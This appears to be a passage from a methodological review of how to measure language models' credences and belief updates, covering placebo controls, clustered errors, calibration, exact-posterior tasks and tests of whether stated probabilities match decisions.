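*One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) finds that, for estimates that rely on a single instrument, standard inference should be sound under this kind of measurement error if reliability is reasonably high. The analysis assumes that the error is unrelated to the true value, and this assumption fails for credences near 0% and 100%.

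### Answers at 0 and 100%

A reading can't exceed 100%, so noise can move the reading of a 99% belief much further down than up. Augenblick and Rabin point out that the error must shrink near 0% and 100% to average zero. Errors also repeat when answers cluster at the ends of the scale.

Suppose a model has credences of 5% and 95% in two groups of claims but always reports them as 0% and 100%. After reasoning, it reports them correctly. The measured updates are +5 and −5 points, and their slope against the reported prior is −0.10, although no belief has changed. Two readings of the prior would agree perfectly, so the reliability would appear to be 1, and neither Blomqvist's correction nor the instrument would change the result.

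Switching to log odds makes this worse, because 0% and 100% become infinite. Reading beliefs from token probabilities avoids most of the piling up. If only stated percentages are available, the researcher should report how many answers are 0% or 100% and repeat the analysis without the questions where B was 0% or 100%. Dropping questions based on A would select for errors in A and bring back regression to the mean.

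Ordinary rounding causes less distortion, at least in the movement test. In a simulation by Augenblick and Rabin, rounding to the nearest 5 points changed the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction by 0.1%, and rounding to the nearest 10 raised it by about 9%. The effect of 5-point rounding varied with the strength of the evidence, from a 1% decrease to a 5% increase.

### Placebo controls

A placebo control repeats the whole measurement without giving the model any information relevant to the claim. It shows how large an update the procedure produces by itself. The table gives the results expected from a sound procedure that has a reliability of 0.80 and uses separate conversations.

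| Control | Expected average | Expected slope | Main sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again with no evidence | Update of 0 | −0.20 | All credences drift in one direction |
| Add irrelevant text of equal length | Update of 0 | −0.20 | A slope above that of the first control |
| Swap evidence between questions | Update of 0 | −0.20 | Credences follow the tone of the text |
| Reverse the order of the evidence | Difference of 0 between the two posteriors | Does not apply | The last item, or the first, counts for more |

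**Asking again with no evidence** measures the noise bias directly. In the invented case, the slope is −0.144 after real reasoning and −0.20 after no reasoning. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.056, and dividing by the reliability gives 0.07. This correction works even if the prior and posterior share part of their error, as long as they share it equally in both conditions. If the real experiment keeps the prior in the context window, the control has to keep it there too, and the control's slope may then be close to zero.

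**Irrelevant text of equal length** tests whether reading or writing a page changes how the model uses the scale. In an experiment on evidence, the model could read an article about restoring a cathedral before answering the question about interest rates. In an experiment on reasoning, it could work through an unrelated problem of similar length. If the model's answers stretched by a factor of 1.2, the slope would rise from −0.20 to −0.04. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model may give extreme answers only after an argument that reaches a conclusion about the claim.

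To **swap evidence**, the researcher pairs each question with an article chosen for a different question. The articles keep their length, style and confidence but are no longer relevant, so the average update should be zero. However, some articles originally supported a Yes and others a No, so their effects can cancel out in that average. The researcher should therefore also measure updates in the direction each article originally supported, and that average should be zero too. The topics have to be far apart, because an article about unemployment is real evidence about interest rates.

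The model has to read the swapped text before it answers. Shuffling the recorded posteriors among the questions afterwards is not an equivalent test, because it makes the priors and posteriors unrelated, which produces a slope of about −1. Fontanari and Santos criticise earlier studies for using such shuffled data to represent "no effect", when a slope of −1 would be a very strong effect.

**Reversing the order** requires at least two pieces of evidence, such as one article for a rate cut and one against. The credence after the first article will depend on which came first, but the final credence shouldn't. He and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models are sensitive to the arrangement of examples in a prompt, so a model may well fail this check. The researcher should take the final credence when the supporting article came last and subtract the final credence when the opposing article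 came last. A habit of favouring the latest text will then produce a positive average difference instead of cancelling out across questions. If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 10 points, a single difference will have a standard deviation of about 14 points, but the average over 200 questions will have a standard error of about 1 point. The check works only if the order carries no information, so it can't be used with articles that reply to each other or with steps of an argument that build on one another.

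A control passes only if its result is precise enough to rule out an artefact as large as the effect under study. An average update of 0 with a margin of error of 10 points doesn't rule out an artefact of up to 10 points.

### Clustered errors and multiple tests

Errors tend to be correlated across repeated runs of one question, as they are across the steps of one chain. Suppose a researcher runs 200 questions ten times each and treats the results as 2,000 independent updates. If the residuals around the fitted line have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the slope is 0.015, and a slope of 0.05 looks highly significant. But if the residuals correlate at 0.5 within a question and the priors correlate at 0.8, the true standard error is about 0.032. The slope is then only 1.6 standard errors from zero, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

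Clustering standard errors by question accounts for the correlation between runs of the same question. An alternative is to draw 200 questions with replacement from the original 200, keep all ten runs of each question together and recalculate the slope. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the slopes form a confidence interval. If twenty of the questions depend on the same central bank decision, they belong in one cluster.

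Clustering also matters for the split prior. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (Lal, Lockhart and colleagues, 2023) replicated 67 published articles and found that researchers often overestimated the strength of their instruments because they ignored clustering and similar dependence, and that the usual t-test often understated the uncertainty. Resampling whole questions and recalculating the instrument's slope each time accounts for both sources of error.

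A study that tests many models and prompts will also find some significant slopes by chance. He et al. published 108 slopes and marked 65 of them as significant at the 5% level. If every true slope were zero and the tests were sound, about five would be significant.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below 0.0005. Benjamini and Hochberg's method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the results called significant. With 65 of 108 p-values below 0.05, its cut-off could be no higher than 0.03, so some of the 65 might no longer count as significant. Neither method corrects p-values that ignore clustering or removes bias. If noise alone produces a slope of −0.20, that slope will be significant under any correction if the study is large enough. Researchers should therefore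 choose one main comparison in advance and test the slope against the matching placebo instead of against zero.

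## Calibrating on questions with known answers

Even with noiseless readings, a model that follows Bayes' rule exactly can have a Martingale Score far from zero. The martingale property holds under the model's own probabilities, but a researcher averages over real questions, where the facts determine which evidence turns up. If 80% of the claims that the model rates at 60% are true, supporting evidence turns up more often than a 60% probability implies, and the model's credences rise on average.

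Researchers can compute the score without an answer key for the questions under study. But they can't interpret it without knowing whether the priors are calibrated, and checking this requires an answer key for similar questions.

### How miscalibrated priors change the slope

The effect is easiest to calculate when the evidence settles every question. Each posterior is then 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the average posterior in a group of claims is the fraction of those claims that are true. In each row of the table, half the claims have the higher prior and half have the lower one.

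| Priors | Share of claims that are true | Average updates | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 70% and 30% | −0.20 and +0.20 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 80% and 20% | +0.20 and −0.20 | +2 |

The overconfident model in the top row seems to move away from its views, and the underconfident model in the bottom row looks extremely entrenched, although both only learned the correct answers.

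Weaker evidence reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. Suppose the underconfident model is given one report per claim, and the reports are right 70% of the time. A favourable report raises the model's probability from 60% to 78%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 39%. By the model's own probabilities, 54% of the reports should be favourable, but because 80% of the claims are true, 62% are. The average posterior is therefore 63.1% instead of 60%, and the slope is +0.31. With evidence of this strength, a slope of 0.10, roughly what He and colleagues found for contested opinions, requires only that about 66% of the claims rated at 60% are true.

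He et al. prove that the slope averages zero if the average update is zero at every level of the prior. Whether this condition holds depends on the sample of questions, and a Bayesian meets it only if its priors are calibrated. They cite language models' poor calibration as a reason for using a judge, but the judge's credences would have to be calibrated too.

On questions with known outcomes, a researcher can tell entrenchment from the correction of a cautious prior. Each update is the difference between the error before it and the error after it, so if all three slopes are calculated against the prior,

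slope of updates = slope of (outcome − prior) − slope of (outcome − posterior)

If priors of 60% and 40% become 70% and 30% on average, the slope of the update against the prior is +1. This equals the slope of the error (the percentage of claims that are true minus the model's probability) against the prior before updating, minus the same slope after updating. If 80% and 20% of the claims are true, the calculation is 2 − 1, and the updates halved the original error. If 60% and 40% are true, it is 0 − (−1), and the updates added error to priors that needed no correction.

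Cautious priors do not seem to fully explain the forecasting results. Set-ups with a slope of about 0.04 tended to have Brier scores above 0.25. A forecaster who is only underconfident has an expected score of at most 0.25, so some of the credences must have been overconfident or on the wrong side of 50%.

### Fitting and checking a correction

To calibrate the priors, a researcher first collects questions with known answers that resemble the target questions in subject, difficulty and wording, then asks the model these questions using the same readout. For forecasts, the events must occur after the model's training data ends. Otherwise the model may remember the outcomes, and its priors will look better than they are on open questions. The researcher should average several readings per question, because noise in single readings looks like overconfidence.

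The researcher then groups the claims by stated credence and draws a reliability diagram, which plots the share of true claims in each group against the group's average credence. If the credences are calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. For a group of 50 claims, 70% of them true, the standard error of that share is about 6.5 percentage points, so small departures from the diagonal are weak evidence of miscalibration.

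A correction replaces each stated credence with the frequency that the diagram suggests. Logistic correction fits two numbers, a and b:

corrected log odds = a + b × stated log odds

If claims rated at 90% and 10% come true 70% and 30% of the time, a is 0 and b is about 0.39, and a stated 75% becomes 60%. Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular shape, only that the corrected values never fall as the stated credence rises. If equal-sized groups of claims rated at 60%, 70% and 80% come true 55%, 70% and 64% of the time, it corrects 60% to 55%, and both 70% and 80% to 67%, the average of the last two groups. Isotonic regression needs more data, and it can map the most extreme groups to exactly 0 or 100%, where the log odds are infinite.

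The researcher then tests the fitted curve on questions that weren't used to fit it. Holding out a random half of the same set shows whether the curve has fitted noise. To test whether it transfers to new subjects, the researcher should hold out whole subjects, for example by fitting the curve on economic forecasts and testing it on elections. If it is off by ten percentage points on elections, the researcher shouldn't expect a smaller error on the target questions.

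Even a good labelled set may be too small to show how a slope should be interpreted. If the priors have a standard deviation of 25 points, a thousand resolved questions give the slope of outcomes on priors a standard error of about 0.055. If the evidence fully revealed the answers, the expected slope of the updates would have the same standard error, which is large compared with the published slopes, mostly between 0 and 0.15. The standard error would be smaller with weaker evidence.

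### Carrying the correction to the posterior

Researchers often have answers that they can use to calibrate the prior but none for the posterior, because they wrote the evidence themselves. Atwell and colleagues were in this position and proposed a way round it. They correct the prior by isotonic regression on the known outcomes, then multiply the odds of the stated posterior by the same factor as the odds of the prior:

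corrected posterior odds = stated posterior odds × (corrected prior odds / stated prior odds)

The formula is an adaptation of a 2002 method for adjusting a classifier when the categories are more or less common in use than in training. The final step is to recalculate the posterior implied by Bayes' rule, using the corrected prior and the model's original likelihoods.

In the recession example, the prior was 0.30, the stated posterior 0.60 and the implied posterior 0.46. Suppose only 20% of the claims the model rates at 30% come true. Correcting the prior to 0.20 lowers the implied posterior to 0.33. If the researcher leaves the stated posterior at 0.60, the discrepancy grows from 14 points to 27. If the researcher instead scales the stated posterior's odds by the same factor as the prior's odds, the stated posterior falls to 0.47 and the discrepancy is 13 points.

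Atwell and colleagues found that, averaged over the models, correcting the prior alone increased the squared error between stated and implied posteriors, and correcting both reduced it, with or without a user's opinion in the prompt.

That reduction comes from measuring the discrepancy in percentage points, not from more Bayesian updates. The correction adds the same amount to the log odds of the stated and implied posteriors, so the discrepancy in log odds doesn't change (it stays at 0.56 in the recession example). But a given difference in log odds covers fewer percentage points near 0 or 100% than near 50%. If isotonic regression maps a prior to exactly 0 or 100%, both posteriors take that same value and the discrepancy disappears. The sycophancy scores, which Atwell and colleagues measure in log odds, hardly changed. The smallest Llama model's score went from 1.163 to 1.165, and GPT-4o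 mini's stayed at 0.075.

The method is more useful for the martingale test, where calibration matters. In the example with reports that are right 70% of the time, it has this effect:

| Treatment | Higher prior | Average posterior | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60% | 63% | +0.31 |
| Correct the prior only | 80% | 63% | −0.56 |
| Carry the correction through the odds | 80% | 80% | 0 |

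Correcting only the prior makes a perfect Bayesian appear to abandon its views. Calibrating the posteriors separately, when their answers are also known, could erase the fault under study. If reasoning raises credences from 80% to 86% and 80% of the claims are true, separate calibration turns the 86% back into 80% and hides the entrenchment.

Applying the prior's odds correction to the posterior assumes that the model's belief was wrong at the start and that the evidence then moved it correctly. If the belief was right and the readout exaggerates it, the curve that corrects the prior should also be used for the posterior. Suppose a readout doubles all log odds, so that a belief that moves from 60% to 75% appears to move from 69% to 90%. The odds method corrects the 90% to 86%, while the curve corrects it to 75%, which is the right answer. Outcomes for the priors alone can't show which case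 applies.

### Value questions

Calibration compares credences with how often the claims are true, but nobody has a list showing which moral claims are true. Atwell and colleagues limit their method to tasks with a ground truth and describe their moral task as lacking one.

Some datasets offer people's verdicts in place of known answers. For example, a researcher could use an online forum's votes to calibrate a model's credences about who was at fault in a quarrel. The corrected credences would be predictions about whom the forum blames, and a model can be well calibrated on those while still being badly overconfident about who was at fault.

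Human verdicts are also inconsistent. He et al. cite an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers independently and their decisions correlated at 0.58. Random errors in 12% of each committee's decisions would produce this correlation if half the papers deserved acceptance. A committee would then accept only 80% of the papers that had a 90% chance of deserving acceptance, so a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident.

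The remaining option is to borrow a calibration curve from forecasts or factual questions, but no outcome can show whether it fits. It may fit poorly. With the model, prompt and reasoning method held fixed, the published slopes were higher for contested opinions than for forecasts in 35 of 36 comparisons. He et al. suggest that entrenchment may be worse where nobody can check the answers. Models might also give more cautious first answers on contested topics, which would raise the slope without any fault in the reasoning. A researcher can at least recalculate the slope under several plausible curves and report whether its sign stays the same.

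When the correct answer is unknown, a known relation between answers can sometimes replace it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, split 100 Reddit posts about personal conflicts into segments and showed models one segment at a time. The models either read the plain facts or heard the story from a simulated poster in a neutral, apologetic or defensive style. Because the facts were the same, the models' credence that the poster was at fault should have been the same. The style made no clear difference to the final verdict, but talking to the poster lowered the credence that they were at fault compared with reading the facts, a bias that can be detected without deciding who was at fault.

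### Tasks with an exact posterior

In games of chance, the experimenter sets the prior and the likelihoods, so can calculate the right posterior. In a classic experiment published in 1966 by the psychologists Phillips and Edwards, people watched chips being drawn from one of two bags and judged which bag it was. Suppose 70% of the chips in one bag and 30% in the other are red, the rest are blue, and a coin toss decided which bag to use. After eight red chips and four blue ones, drawn with replacement, the likelihood ratio is (7/3)⁴, or about 30, so the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag is 97%.

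Such a task also gives the model calibrated priors. If the experimenter tells the model that the mostly red bag had a 20, 40, 60 or 80% chance of being selected, and selects it that often, a Bayesian's expected slope is zero. If the model accepts those figures as its priors, miscalibration can't explain a nonzero slope.

Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In their simplest task, they showed a model 100 tosses of a coin that landed heads 25, 50 or 75% of the time. After each toss, they asked the model to predict the next one and recorded the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. They swapped the letters to cancel any preference for one of them. The formula given earlier for a coin of unknown bias gives the exact answer.

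The models' answers usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. The smaller models could also give noticeably different answers depending on whether they were shown the tosses one by one or all in a single prompt.

Some of the overshooting may come from how the belief is measured. A model that must name one outcome may always pick the more likely one, as with forecasts counted over repeated answers, so a token probability close to 100% doesn't necessarily mean the model is almost certain of that outcome. Asking for the chance of heads as a percentage would help to distinguish near-certainty from consistently picking the more likely side.

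In a harder task, Samanta and colleagues described four types of film viewer, based on real ratings. Each model saw 50 ratings by a new viewer, with the films' names hidden, and had to infer the viewer's type and predict the rating of another film. The table compares the probabilities from four of the seven models with the exact ones. A distance of 0 means the two sets of probabilities are identical, and 100 means they don't overlap.

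| Model | Distance for viewer type | Distance for next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Larger models were better at working out the type of viewer but worse at giving probabilities for the next rating. Telling a model which type it had inferred modestly improved some models' predictions. The exact answer was calculated from the full distribution of ratings for each type, while the models were given only averages. This can explain why the models' answers differed from the exact answer, but not why the gap for ratings was wider in larger models.

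Poker adds an opponent whose bets carry information. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 credences from Llama 3.1 70B during two-player games. They compared these with two posteriors, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, while the reference gave them 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence, with a correlation of about 0.06.

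The model's credences were slightly closer to the cards-only posterior than to the one that included the opponent's actions. This comparison is not decisive, because the second posterior depends on assumptions about how the opponent plays, and different assumptions could reasonably lead to different credences.

The models in both studies date from 2024. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, in an artificial laboratory called ProteinWorld. Each of its five worlds had eight invented classes of protein and six experiments, with random parameters, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. The prompt gave the prior and all the distributions needed to calculate the posterior.

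With reasoning switched on, the newer models came close to the exact posterior regardless of how many experiments they had been shown. Their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method it needed, but it had no way to run one, so it made up the results or used crude approximations. When given a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation and got close to the right answer.

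### From supplied numbers to open questions

If a model can't report 97% after the draws from the bag, either its updating or the readout is faulty, and there is little reason to trust the same model and readout on a question about interest rates. A success shows that the model can do the calculation and that the readout can express the result.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* also tested three models on real forecasting questions. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Noise probably contributed, as in other coherence tests. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, Gemma 4 broke the rules in only one of 30 scenarios. Gemma also matched the exact reasoner in the simpler version of ProteinWorld. It can evidently apply the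 rules to numbers in its context, but these results don't show that it does so when nobody supplies the numbers, or that its separate forecasts come from one consistent set of beliefs.

Results don't transfer reliably between known-answer tasks either. In the sentence-completion tests by Imran and colleagues, the larger models' updates correlated with the expected updates at above 0.7 but were less than half the expected size. In poker, the correlation was close to zero and the updates were several times too large. The models and readouts also differed, so the task may not be the only cause, but neither result would have been a good basis for predicting the other.

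Researchers can make the test questions more like open questions by removing the supplied numbers in stages. First, the prompt states the prior and the likelihoods. Next, the model has to learn them from a record of past cases. Finally, the model answers forecasting questions whose outcomes are already known, judging the likelihoods from its own knowledge. The stage at which performance breaks down shows which ability is missing. If the model still does well in the final stage, that is fairly good evidence about its forecasts on unresolved questions on the same subjects, and weaker evidence about anything else.

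### Models trained to hold a chosen belief

Exact posteriors show what a model should believe, but testing whether a readout detects its actual beliefs requires a positive control, a model known to have a particular belief. A researcher can create one by training the belief into a model, as Zahraei and colleagues did in their judge study, using invented documents about a fictional person.

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models beliefs about themselves. They took six beliefs from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory of depression: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. For each belief, they trained a copy of each of ten open models (1.7 to 70 billion parameters) on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions hardly ever named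 the belief.

Clinicians wrote a questionnaire with 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. The researchers treated the reply with the highest length-adjusted probability as the model's choice. On questions about topics outside the training, such as memory and coping, the models chose the reply that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. The trained models reached 31 to 41%, compared with 16.7% for chance.

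In three of the models, the placebo was training on emotionally neutral replies. It did not reproduce the overall pattern, but it raised the choice of "worthy" replies by 14 to 24 points. Copies trained to feel worthy rose only 5 to 17 points more than that. Without this control, a researcher would have attributed their entire rise to the implanted belief.

The beliefs also affected other tasks. Models trained to see themselves as incapable sometimes replied "I don't know" to factual questions that they had answered correctly. They did this roughly three to six times as often as models trained to see themselves as capable. Describing a persona in the prompt seemed to work differently from training. Its effect on the questionnaire almost disappeared after Wu and colleagues controlled for how closely each reply resembled the description, but the effect of training remained after a similar control.

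Wu and colleagues did not ask their models for credences, but a researcher could use those models to test a readout by asking each copy how likely it is to answer a set of factual questions correctly. The numbers should be lowest for the copy trained to feel incapable, higher for the neutral copy, and highest for the copy trained to feel capable. Identical numbers would mean that the readout misses something that changes the model's behaviour. This tests only the direction of the differences, because nobody knows what credence the training produced.

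Trained beliefs may also be unusually easy to detect. None of the six beliefs dominated the models' choices before training, which then used hundreds of examples that all pushed in one direction. People's beliefs about themselves are more mixed. Among 515 adults who took a shorter version of the questionnaire, those who chose replies for one negative belief were almost as likely to choose replies for another. A model's ordinary opinion about interest rates presumably comes from many scattered and conflicting texts, so it may be closer to those adults' mixed beliefs than to a trained one. A readout that detects the trained belief could still miss such a weaker opinion.

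## Comparing stated credences with decisions

If a model gives a rate cut a 75% chance, its advice should fit that figure. When a user in a new conversation asks whether to take a fixed-rate or variable-rate loan, the model should favour the variable rate more than it would if its credence were 40%. If the advice is unrelated to the stated credence, the number may be only plausible text.

The credence and the decision should come from separate conversations, as should the prior and the posterior. Economists have found that asking people for their beliefs can change what they do next, so Yamin and colleagues asked for the credence and the decision in separate context windows.

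A decision also depends on preferences. One doctor may order a test at a 10% chance of disease, while another waits until the chance is 30% because she worries more about needless tests. Researchers can't use money to determine a language model's preferences, so Yamin and colleagues derived two conditions that should hold whatever those preferences are, provided that the model's stated credence is the belief that guides its decisions.

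Both conditions follow from a loose model of choice. The agent sets the probabilities of its possible actions, q, to maximise

expected utility under its belief − C(q)

The penalty C allows for choices that are partly random or that stay close to a habit. The main restriction is that utility depends only on the action and the outcome. If it could also depend on other details of the case, a preference for diagnosing men would explain why a model diagnoses men, and any pattern of choices could be explained without attributing a belief to the model.

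### Sufficiency

The first condition is that once the researcher knows the credence, the decision should reveal nothing more about the outcome.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease. In separate conversations, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If 18 of the 40 (45%) and 12 of the 60 (20%) have the disease, the model's decisions used information that its stated credences left out.

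This test requires knowing the outcomes, but a model can pass it without being calibrated. If half the patients in each group had the disease, the stated credence of 30% would be badly wrong, but the model would still pass because its decisions would add no information about who had the disease beyond that credence.

Yamin and colleagues used the same medical tasks and models as in their total-probability test, including GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning. Each task had 200 patients, and the researchers repeated every question five times. They asked each model whether it could make a decision about the patient and what it would decide if it had to. The model could therefore diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

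They rejected sufficiency in all 16 combinations of model and task. Recalibrating the credences first led to the same conclusion.

To measure the size of the gap, they trained one random forest to predict the disease from the credence alone and another to predict it from the credence and the decision. In the example with 100 patients, knowing the decision would reduce the mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.195, or by about 7%. The table gives the reductions that Yamin and colleagues found, in per cent. A negative number means that adding the decision made the predictions worse. (The diabetes figure for Llama is calculated from the published averages.)

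| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Crying | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

The average is about 5 or 6% for the three stronger set-ups and 15% for Llama. The exception is heart disease, where even the stronger models' decisions added a good deal.

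A rejection doesn't show that a model is hiding something, because noise in the readout can produce one. Suppose a model correctly believes that some patients have a 20% chance of disease and others 40%, and it diagnoses only the second group. If random error makes it report 30% for both groups, the disease rate among patients rated at 30% will be 40% for those it diagnosed and 20% for the rest. The model will fail the test because of this difference, even though it acted on its belief and tried to report it.

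In this example, adding the decision reduces the squared error by about 5%, which is close to the average for the stronger models. The errors of 10 points are also realistic, since the standard deviation of the answers averaged between 9 and 11 points for each model when Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question. Noise could explain much of the gap for the stronger models if the test used single readings. It is less likely to explain the gap for Llama, whose repeated answers varied no more than those of the others.

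However, Llama's credences depended far more on the prompt than the other models' did. An alternative prompt told each model that its estimate would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest reporting. Credences under this prompt typically differed from those under the standard prompt by 22 points for Llama and by 7 to 11 points for the others. A researcher who runs the sufficiency test should average several readings of each credence, with different wordings, before concluding that the model has information that its stated credences don't reflect.

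### Monotonicity

A model that reports random numbers and acts at random passes the sufficiency test, because its decisions contain no information about the outcome. It fails the second condition, which is that choices should shift steadily towards actions that are worth more if the claim is true as the model's credence rises. Researchers can test this condition without knowing any outcomes, so it also works for unresolved forecasts and contested claims.

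With two actions, the share of diagnoses should never fall as the credence rises. A third action, deferring, complicates this because a model may choose it most often at middling credences. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a value from 0 to 1 for how much better it is when the patient has the disease than when the patient doesn't. The average value of the chosen actions should then rise from each credence band to the next.

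Here is an invented example with three bands:

| Credence | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Middle | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| High | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Ruling out the disease has a value of 0 and diagnosing it has a value of 1. If deferring has a value of 0.5, the averages are 0.125, 0.35 and 0.75, which rise from each band to the next, so the choices pass. Nobody knows the model's real values, so a computer searches for those that make the smallest step between neighbouring bands as large as possible. The size of that step is the score. In this example, a value of about 0.82 for deferring makes both steps 0.34, so the score is 0.34. A positive score means that choices shift at every step, and a negative one means that no set of values can make the averages rise throughout.

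Yamin and colleagues used five bands. They count a result as strictly monotonic if the whole 95% confidence interval is above zero, which was true for 9 of the 16 combinations. Six of the other intervals included zero, and one, for Llama on fever, was entirely below it. All four models were strictly monotonic on crying, but none were on diabetes.

A model that uses its credence can still score near zero, because the steps are small if it makes nearly the same choice for every patient. It might do so because it treats a missed case as so serious that it acts even at low credences. Researchers can address this by offering decisions with different stakes, so that some of them are close calls.

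The two conditions are also jointly sufficient. If both are met, some near-rational agent who actually held the stated credences would have produced the same pattern of credences, decisions and outcomes.

### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

The sufficiency test treats a single stated number as the belief. Smolin and Wilder instead treat the belief as a hidden quantity that every answer reflects imperfectly. If a model has such a belief, a researcher should be able to infer it from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the rest.

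Nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, responded to 500 cases in each of three domains (kidney disease, the game Werewolf and survey experiments). Each case came with 16 prompts. Three were questions about probability, answered with a number, one of five ranges or a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, the model had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote to eliminate the player. Twelve of those included a probability threshold, the costs of errors or the terms of a bet.

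In their statistical model, the stated number varies around the hidden belief. For each decision, the odds that the model acts depend on how far the belief is above or below a threshold:

odds of acting = (odds of the belief / odds at the threshold)^b

Suppose the threshold is 1/3, which is odds of 0.5, and b is 3. At a belief of 50%, the odds of acting are (1 / 0.5)³, or 8 to 1, so the model acts 89% of the time. At a belief of 20%, it acts 11% of the time. A larger b makes the switch from not acting to acting sharper. Smolin and Wilder estimate the threshold and b for each decision from about two thirds of the cases, then make predictions on held-out cases.

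They predicted the decisions from the probability answers, and vice versa. They measured concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Weaker models scored much lower, and the scores broadly followed their ranking on a general index of capability.

Treating a belief as a single number is a strong assumption, so Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two hidden numbers and another with more flexible curves. Neither predicted the answers noticeably better. Predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate on a type of decision or a domain left out of the fitting, but those for weaker models became considerably less accurate.

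Asking 16 questions for every credence would take many queries, so it matters how well one stated probability predicts decisions alone. If all the other answers predict a decision with a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability predicts it with 0.87, the stated probability has 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%, of the predictive power above the chance level of 0.50. In the best models, this share was over 90%. Stated probabilities were much poorer summaries in weak models, whose hidden beliefs were also less predictive.

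Like the monotonicity test, this method needs no outcomes. Smolin and Wilder used outcomes in a separate check of sufficiency, with the inferred belief in place of the stated one. The remaining link between decisions and outcomes was small for the most capable models, below 5% of the outcome's base rate on average. This is consistent with noise causing part of the failure in the medical tasks. The check is lenient, though, because the inferred belief is based on all 16 answers, including the decision under test.

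The prompts may also have produced closer agreement between credences and decisions than other prompts would. The models were told to reason before every answer, and in four of the decisions they were told to act if the probability exceeded a given figure. A model has to estimate the probability to follow that second instruction, so the comparison is partly between two statements of the same estimate. The bets and the plain decisions are better evidence that the credence guides what the model does.

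### One decision in three framings

Twelve of the decisions came in matched triplets, which present the same choice in three ways. For kidney disease, one triplet had these terms:

| Framing | Terms | At a credence of 25% | At a credence of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% | Don't screen | Screen |
| Costs | Missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm | Screening costs 0.75, not screening 0.50 | Screening costs 0.60, not screening 0.80 |
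| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not | Expected loss of 0.25 | Expected gain of 0.20 |

If p is the credence, screening has an expected loss of 1 − p, because it is wasted on a healthy patient, and not screening has an expected loss of 2p, so screening is better if p is above 1/3. The bet has an expected value of 2p − (1 − p), which is positive above the same threshold. More generally, when a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, or a bet pays r to 1, the threshold is 1 / (r + 1). Smolin and Wilder also used values of 4, 9 and 19 for r, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

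A model that acts on its credence and follows the instructions should switch decisions at the same credence in all three framings. The strongest models came close. Weaker models had systematically different thresholds for the same decision, and often needed a higher credence to accept a bet.

These framing effects can make a consistent belief look inconsistent. Suppose a model acts when its belief is above 30% if the prompt describes costs, but only when it is above 50% if the prompt describes a bet. With a belief of 40%, it will screen the patient but turn down the bet. Those two answers alone might suggest that the model has no stable belief, although in both framings it becomes more willing to act as its belief rises. Smolin and Wilder therefore think that even weaker models can have degrees of belief, though perhaps not on a scale that matches the probabilities they state.

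The triplets also help to explain why a model's decision doesn't match its stated credence. Risk aversion could make a model refuse a favourable bet, and Smolin and Wilder don't count that as irrational. But risk aversion can't explain a failure in the threshold framing, which mentions no gains or losses. If a model is told to screen above 33.3%, reports 40% and doesn't screen, it has either misapplied the instruction or used a different credence from the one it reported.

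### Where reports and decisions come apart

Other studies have found larger gaps. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet on events in the direction of their stated beliefs. Smolin and Wilder cite the paper as evidence that models act inconsistently with their stated beliefs. Yamin and colleagues consider it the closest work to their own, but point out that it lacks a formal account of when a belief and an action should correspond. Without one, a betting test could count a general reluctance to bet as a gap between belief and action.

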